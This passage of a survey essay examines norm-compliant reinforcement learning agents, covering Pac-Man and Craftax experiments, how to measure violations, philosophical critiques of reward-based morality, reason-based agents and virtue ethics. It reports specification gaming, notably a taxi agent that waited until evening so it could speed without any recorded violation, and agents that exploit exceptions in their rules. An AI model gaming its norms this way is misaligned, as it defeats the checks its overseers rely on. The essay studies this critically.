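Some of PPO's loss in score was also avoidable. When the researchers added the duty to stand still after eating a ghost, PPO's score rose from 909 to 1,030, while violations of the other two norms barely changed. An extra duty cannot raise the best score available to a compliant agent, so the better policy was available even without that duty, and PPO had failed to find it. After allowing for the few extra ghosts it ate, more than 100 points of the loss were avoidable.

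DQN agents that learned from images of the game instead of a list of features obeyed the plain ban even better, eating about one ghost in 1,000 games. They had more trouble with the Vegetarian set because both ghosts turn pale when scared. On the sets that combine the ban with the duty to eat, training failed to produce policies worth testing. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this failure to the delay between not eating a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points.

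### Four methods in one survival game

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, a manuscript still under review, compares different methods of enforcing the same norm. Its agents play Craftax, where they gather resources, make tools and try to stay alive. The researchers set three norms and trained each agent on one of them:

- No Killing: do not kill harmless creatures such as cows. They are easy food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
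- Sustainability: harvest at most 8 units of wood per episode. Each further unit is a violation.
- Proportional Force: do not kill a hostile creature that is more than 5 squares away.

The first method gave a fixed penalty of 10 per violation and ended the episode at the first violation, at the fourth or not at all, depending on the version. The second multiplied that penalty by one of five weights from 0.1 to 10. The third used a Lagrangian method to limit average violations to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 per episode. The fourth set a budget for each episode and made further reward nearly worthless once the agent exceeded it. Every agent had the same network and trained with PPO for a billion steps. Three runs per setting and some control experiments brought the total to 183 runs.

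Without norms, the agent had an average return of 37.1 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. The fixed penalties and the strictest weights and budgets brought killing close to zero but reduced returns to between 30.9 and 31.9. Under the tightest Lagrangian limit, the agent still killed a creature in 48% of episodes, with a return of 34.3. Across their settings, all four methods showed nearly the same trade-off between average return and average violations.

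The researchers attribute the loss of 5 to 6 points to compliance itself in this game, not to a fault of any method. The methods' similar results support this view, since one that trained badly should have scored lower than the others. But all four used the same network, algorithm and amount of training. If PPO is slow to learn farming, for instance, every method would show the same avoidable loss.

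Proportional Force gives a simple check for avoidable losses in performance. Even without the norm, agents attacked distant enemies only about 14 times in a million steps, so obeying it should barely reduce performance. Most agents did lose little. One variant, which learned its utility function from examples instead of using the researchers' formula, lost about 1.5 points and was no safer. None of its examples contained more than one violation, and at high returns the learned function rated three violations above one. However, returns varied so much between runs that the loss may be partly chance.

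### Looking at the worst episodes

The methods differ more in how they spread violations across episodes. The researchers measured this by averaging the number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes. The table compares three No Killing agents with similar returns, each tested in about 2,400 episodes.

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth |
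|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The budgeted agent's return was 2.9 lower than that of the agent without norms, and the Lagrangian agent's was 2.7 lower. The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error, so controlling each episode instead of the average did not measurably reduce the return here.

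The advantage over the Lagrangian agent is real but small, and unsurprising, since that agent had to limit only its average. The comparison with the weighted agent seems to favor the budget, although the researchers call it generous to the weighted agent because that agent's return is higher. Agents further up the curve get higher returns but also kill more, so a longer tail is to be expected. The next weight they tested gave a return of 32.9 and an average of 1.18 in the worst tenth. Halfway between the two weighted agents, at a return of 34.1, the worst tenth would average roughly 1.7. The budget still does better than that, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

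In a control experiment, weighted agents observed the same running totals as the budgeted agent. Their worst episodes hardly improved, which suggests that the difference came from the objective rather than the extra information.

Looser budgets brought no benefit. With a budget of four kills, the agent's return was 33.2 and its worst tenth averaged 2.10. The agent with a weight of 0.1 had a similar average in its worst tenth and earned about 2 points more overall. Both agents lose 1 point of utility per kill, and their objectives differ only in episodes with more than four kills, which the weighted agent rarely has. With perfect training, the two should behave almost alike, so the 2-point gap probably reflects imperfect training. The researchers report that discounting distorts the training of budgeted agents, by about 3 points in No Killing.

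In Sustainability, the budget seemed to help more. At a return of about 34.5, the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations with a budget of one and 3.73 with the Lagrangian limit. The researchers treat this as a weaker test, partly because one run collapsed. All the results come from one game with three runs per setting. Two of the paper's tables also give different figures, 48% and 56%, for the share of episodes in which the budgeted agent kills.

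### What a fair measurement needs

The way a test counts violations can hide differences between agents. Craftax records a kill of each type of creature only once per episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would look the same as one that killed a single cow. The researchers therefore counted every death. They also tested all agents without penalties or early endings, because an agent whose episodes stopped at the first violation could never have had a second.

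Avoidable drops in performance are easy to find when the best score a compliant agent can get is known. The taxi in Alcaraz's basic test fell 2 points short of that score because its input gave the time only in blocks of five steps. The taxi could not tell when the morning was about to end, so it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger. More precise input might have recovered both points without any change to the norms.

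Measuring too early in training can also overstate how much compliance reduces task performance. In another version of the taxi test, average reward and violations both fell early in training. The taxi had learned not to stop on the road for one passenger but had not yet found the other, who was waiting at a parking spot. The reward later recovered.

Each method also needs its penalties or limits tuned and then a new test. A search through 100 combinations will favour some that were just lucky, so Neufeld and colleagues trained new policies before reporting their results. They also tried an alternative set of penalties on HungryVegetarian. With DQN, this set was clearly better by their own formula at b = 10. It cut violations of the duty to eat from 0.17 to 0.08 per game and violations of the ban from 0.21 to 0.05, while lowering the score by only 41 points.

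Rare violations take many test episodes to detect. A robot that commits a violation once in 100 trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 test trips without one, and it takes about 300 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Averaging over only the worst tenth of trips doesn't help much, because the result would still be only 0.1 violations per trip. Even the 2,400 episodes per setting in Craftax would probably not include a violation that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

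Somebody also has to watch what the agent does. The taxi that waited until evening so that it could speed had a perfect score and no recorded violations. Alcaraz discovered this behavior by watching a run of the finished policy.

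## Whether a norm-compliant agent is a moral agent

Alcaraz's taxi broke no recorded norm when it waited until evening so that it could speed, but few people would call it a moral driver. Better norms might fix that case, but some critics think an agent can comply perfectly with its norms without acting morally. Experiments can settle the part of this dispute that concerns what the agent will do. The rest is about which agents deserve to be called moral.

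### A penalty makes wrongdoing look like a purchase

Unlike rewards, which come in degrees, an act is either right or wrong. When the delivery robot gains more reward from trespassing than it loses to the penalty, it trespasses anyway, and its total reward doesn't show that the act was wrong.

Knoks and Slavkovik analyse this problem using metanormative theory, which studies what morality, self-interest and other sources of "ought" have in common. They describe four main categories of normative terms.

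| Category | Examples | What the terms describe | Can a reward signal express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, forbidden | acts and policies | no |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better | acts and policies | yes |
| Fittingness | justified, appropriate | responses to a situation | no |
| Reason-related | reason for, reason against | facts that favour or oppose an act | yes, with difficulty |

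Fittingness depends on why somebody acts. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes does not. A reward for donating would be the same in both cases.

A reward signal represents reasons poorly because an act usually has several reasons for and against it, while the signal is one number. Suppose a person breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The child's life outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts, which is why the person owes the friend an apology. If the rescue adds 100 to the reward and the broken promise subtracts 1, the agent receives only the total of 99, which doesn't show that a promise was broken.

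The best reply is that "right" and "wrong" apply to policies instead of rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik suggest giving morality its own reward function, so that an act is morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises this moral reward. If the robot's moral reward is −1 for each trespass, crossing the garden is wrong with or without roadworks, even if the robot crosses to earn more task reward, because the task reward doesn't affect whether an act is right.

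This definition gives an odd result when every option breaks a norm. At the end of the one-way alley, each of the robot's three options breaks one norm, so all three maximise the moral reward and count as right. Knoks and Slavkovik also describe right and wrong as independent of the alternatives, but a policy is optimal only if no alternative is better.

A tester can easily check whether a robot weighs a norm against other gains by raising the gain from trespassing and watching what the robot does. A robot with a penalty of 5 for trespassing will trespass once the gain exceeds 5, while a robot that gives the norm strict priority never will.

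### Three proposals judged by this standard

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three earlier methods. They credit Abel and colleagues with an ethical utility function, which gives moral terms something to refer to. But this function makes killing three people the right act whenever the hidden state is "death". The agent can also ask a companion which act is ethical, and its best policy is to ask and then obey. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this policy is only incidentally moral, since the agent adopts it to maximise expected reward. This objection seems weak because the only reward in the problem is the moral one.

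Knoks and Slavkovik are most critical of Noothigattu and colleagues, whose agent infers a reward from demonstrations of Pac-Man sparing ghosts. The inferred reward is −0.97 for eating a ghost but also 0.55 for eating all the food, probably because the demonstrators were trying to win as well. It therefore mixes morality with the task. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling anything this Pac-Man does moral or immoral, and they would have to say the same even if he never ate a ghost.

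The agents built by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come closest to the standard, because they have a separate reward for each value. However, the ranking of values is fixed, whereas most philosophers think the importance of a promise, for example, varies with the situation. Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement as a moral value, because an agent that ranks it above others learns to put its own goal before some moral ones. This objection does not affect the test with the simulated car, where achievement ranked last.

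By the same standard, norm-guided learning and the ordered restraining bolt do well, since both record violations separately from the task. But these verdicts mostly reflect how a designer describes the agent. A robot that keeps separate records behaves the same as one that keeps a single total if their totals are equal. Separate records do make it easier to check what the robot has learned.

### Complying with norms that others have settled

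An engineer may reply that none of this matters as long as the robot complies with the norms set for it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) calls this moral compliance, which means upholding rules for decisions that somebody else has already made, and distinguishes it from moral decision-making. The paper argues that AI suits moral compliance because it processes large amounts of information and follows rules reliably.

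Reward learners follow rules less reliably than this argument requires. They exploit exceptions, as the taxi did, and make mistakes in situations that their training did not cover. The division of labour also fails when the settled norms conflict or do not cover the case. Somebody then has to make a moral decision, even if only by choosing a penalty, a limit or a filter. The engineer's reply is therefore a good defence of the robot when the situation is ordinary and somebody has thought the norms through.

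### Giving the agent reasons

Another objection is that the agent cannot justify what it does. If asked why it took the street, it could answer only that "it maximized the reward", which Knoks and Slavkovik call uninformative. A useful answer would name a fact that counts in favour of the act, such as that a person was drowning.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed an agent that derives its obligations from such facts. Lisa Dargasz built and tested a version in her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People can fall into the water by themselves or be knocked off the bridge by the agent, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out.

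The agent represents each reason as a default rule, which a stronger rule can defeat, as in the normative supervisor:

- person on the bridge → do not push them off
- person in the water → rescue them

The approach builds on a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the morally relevant facts from the labels of the current state and finds the rules they trigger.
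2. It works out which actions comply with each resulting obligation. If no action complies with all of them, the obligations conflict.
3. In a conflict, it follows the higher-ranked rule. If neither rule ranks higher, it picks one at random.
4. If it has to perform a moral task, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that task takes control. If it only has to respect a restriction, a filter removes the actions that would probably violate it, and the agent continues its delivery with the rest.

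The agent learns the rules and their ranking from a judge, whereas the supervisor needs its rules in advance. If the agent drives past a drowning person because it is avoiding somebody on the bridge, the judge names the obligation it should have met, "rescue", and the reason, "person in the water". The agent adds this rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it was following. From then on, it resolves the conflict this way whenever these facts recur.

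### What the bridge tests showed

Dargasz compared this reason-based agent with one trained by ethical embedding. The judge had taught the reason-based agent to give rescues priority over the ban on pushing. Each agent delivered the package in all 1,000 of its test episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with a person in the water | Episodes with a rescue | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based | 631 | 631 | 44 |
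| Ethical embedding | 874 | 874 | 0 |

The reason-based agent detected a conflict in 44 episodes and pushed 44 people. This suggests it pushed people only when a rescue took priority, as the judge had taught it. The other agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where somebody would fall in, and it waited there. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

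The agent without reasons produced better outcomes. Dargasz defends the reason-based agent by assuming that the judge does not know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push somebody in. Under that assumption, hurrying is defensible. But the agent's rules contain only facts, so it could not use these probabilities even if the judge knew them.

In further tests, Dargasz gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the person off the bridge and started the agent in the conflict 1,000 times at each of two drowning risks. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed the rescue 761 times and pushed somebody 456 times. When the chance was 30%, it completed the rescue 413 times and pushed somebody 450 times. The agent could cite the same reason in both cases, although hurrying was much harder to justify in the second.

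The agent's reasons also carried over to new situations better than its skills did. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent still recognised its duty but often drove to the old place. It carried out 99 rescues in 396 episodes with a person in the water, compared with 61 in 791 for the agent trained by ethical embedding. To repair the reason-based agent, Dargasz had to train only a new rescue network, while the other agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map, calculating the weight took more than the two hours she allowed.

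The agent's reasons explain which duty it follows but not how it carries that duty out. Under the judge's rules, the agent was supposed to keep off the bridge while somebody was crossing, but the agent's network had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge was a program whose rules Dargasz had written, so the moral content was still stipulated even though the agent had learned its reasons from feedback. She envisages people as judges, which raises the question of whose judgement should count.

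### Reasons for a language model

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other agents, including language models. A moral module derives which kinds of action are permitted, a decision module picks the most useful action among them, and a guard blocks the action if it does not comply.

Their example is an imaginary AI therapist with rules to protect private data and to follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the therapist does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the risk, and the system adds a rule to do so, ranked above privacy. Later the patient sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule to follow patients' wishes, and the system has no ranking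 for the two.

In this case the moral module permits both actions, and the decision module chooses between them. This is better than choosing at random, because the decision module can estimate the danger. But it leaves the hardest moral choice to a module that pursues the therapist's ordinary goal. If that goal is to keep patients satisfied, the therapist may stay silent. The example only illustrates the design. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept programs and say that the full system has yet to be evaluated.

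Sceptics would say that even a working norm-compliant agent acts in accordance with reasons without acting for them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists this objection among the usual arguments against artificial moral agency, along with the lack of consciousness and moral understanding. *Artificial Persons* (2026) replies that if people can tell when a system is not acting from a given reason, they can presumably also tell when it is.

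If the bridge agent's rule about people in the water is deleted, its rescue network should never take control. That result would show that the reason the agent cites is also a cause of what it does. An explanation that a language model writes after acting might fail this kind of test, because changing the stated reason might not change the action. No such test can show whether the agent understands why drowning is bad.

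### Habits that outlast enforcement

Virtue ethics judges character as well as conduct. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person, whose feelings agree with the right act, and a continent one, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise. A robot whose Q-values favour entering the garden resembles the continent person when a filter keeps it out, and it will trespass on its next trip if the filter fails.

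Ghasemi and Crowley object that rules are brittle in ambiguous or changing conditions and can secure compliance without creating lasting habits. Their roadmap for training such habits has four parts:

- Social learning: agents pick up good habits by watching others, who can be imperfect models. Earlier work found that watching peers can speed up learning, but Ghasemi and Crowley say that its ethical side needs more study.
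- Several objectives: each virtue has its own reward, and limits guard against serious harm. The methods exist, as ethical embedding and constrained MDPs show, but researchers have mostly used them to enforce norms.
- Affinity-based learning: in an earlier trial, based on the video game *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as the penalty for departing from the model policy grew. The trial had only one agent and a fixed probability of arrest.
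- Other ethical traditions: for example, the Daoist idea of *wu wei* could become a reward for reversible actions with little impact. This remains a suggestion.

Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch a system that would combine several policies. A guard first blocks actions that break non-negotiable rules. A router then chooses between a virtue policy and a utilitarian one, depending on the context. They report no experiments with it. The guard is a concession to their opponents, since it keeps the hard rules they criticise and relies on continued enforcement.

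Their partner-swap and incentive-reversal tests would measure how long good behaviour lasts. Suppose the robot has learned with a penalty of 5 and values the garden at 2 and the street at 3, and the designer then removes the penalty. If the robot corrects a tenth of the error after each trip, three exploratory crossings raise its estimate for the garden to 2.5, 2.95 and about 3.36. The garden's estimate is then higher than the street's, so the robot trespasses on nearly every trip.

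A robot that trained with a filter has never entered the garden, so its estimate for the garden may still be at the starting value of 0. If the designer removes the filter, the robot needs six crossings before it prefers the garden. This reflects a lower starting estimate, not a better character than that of the robot that trained with a penalty. If the designer stops all learning after training, both robots keep to the street forever. A test of lasting virtue therefore has to use an agent that is still learning, and has to distinguish good habits from slow learning.

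Affinity-based learning has the same problem. The term that draws the agent towards the model policy is part of what the agent maximises. If the designer removes it and training continues, the habit will fade wherever the task rewards something else. A lasting habit isn't always desirable either, since the garden's owner may later lift the ban.

Experiments can do more to answer the virtue objection than the other objections. Researchers can measure how much a robot's behaviour deteriorates when enforcement stops, and compare that with the performance lost by keeping enforcement in place. If the robot kept behaving well without enforcement, whether it had a virtue or only a stable policy would still depend on what we mean by "virtue".

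### Responsibility and the word "moral"

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define a moral agent broadly, as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. Knoks and Slavkovik note that reinforcement learning agents are well placed to meet this definition. A robot that has never encountered a norm can also meet it, since it can still hurt somebody. A stricter definition, which requires reflection or responsibility, may exclude every machine. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that weak versions of machine ethics fall short of what people normally mean by having an ethics, while strong versions may describe nothing that exists.

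Jahn and colleagues avoid the choice by treating their systems as if they were moral agents, without claiming that they are. This is enough for engineering, because none of the tests above depends on calling a system a moral agent.

The label matters more for deciding who is responsible for harm. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that AI systems are not moral agents, because designers can easily make them respond to incentives or stop responding to them. A fine deters the delivery robot only while its reward function includes fines, and the company can remove them at any time. The framework therefore requires organisations to keep AI systems within networks of human moral agents. Floridi and Sanders call some machines moral agents, but they separate moral agency from responsibility. On both accounts, the delivery company should pay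 if its robot tramples a garden.
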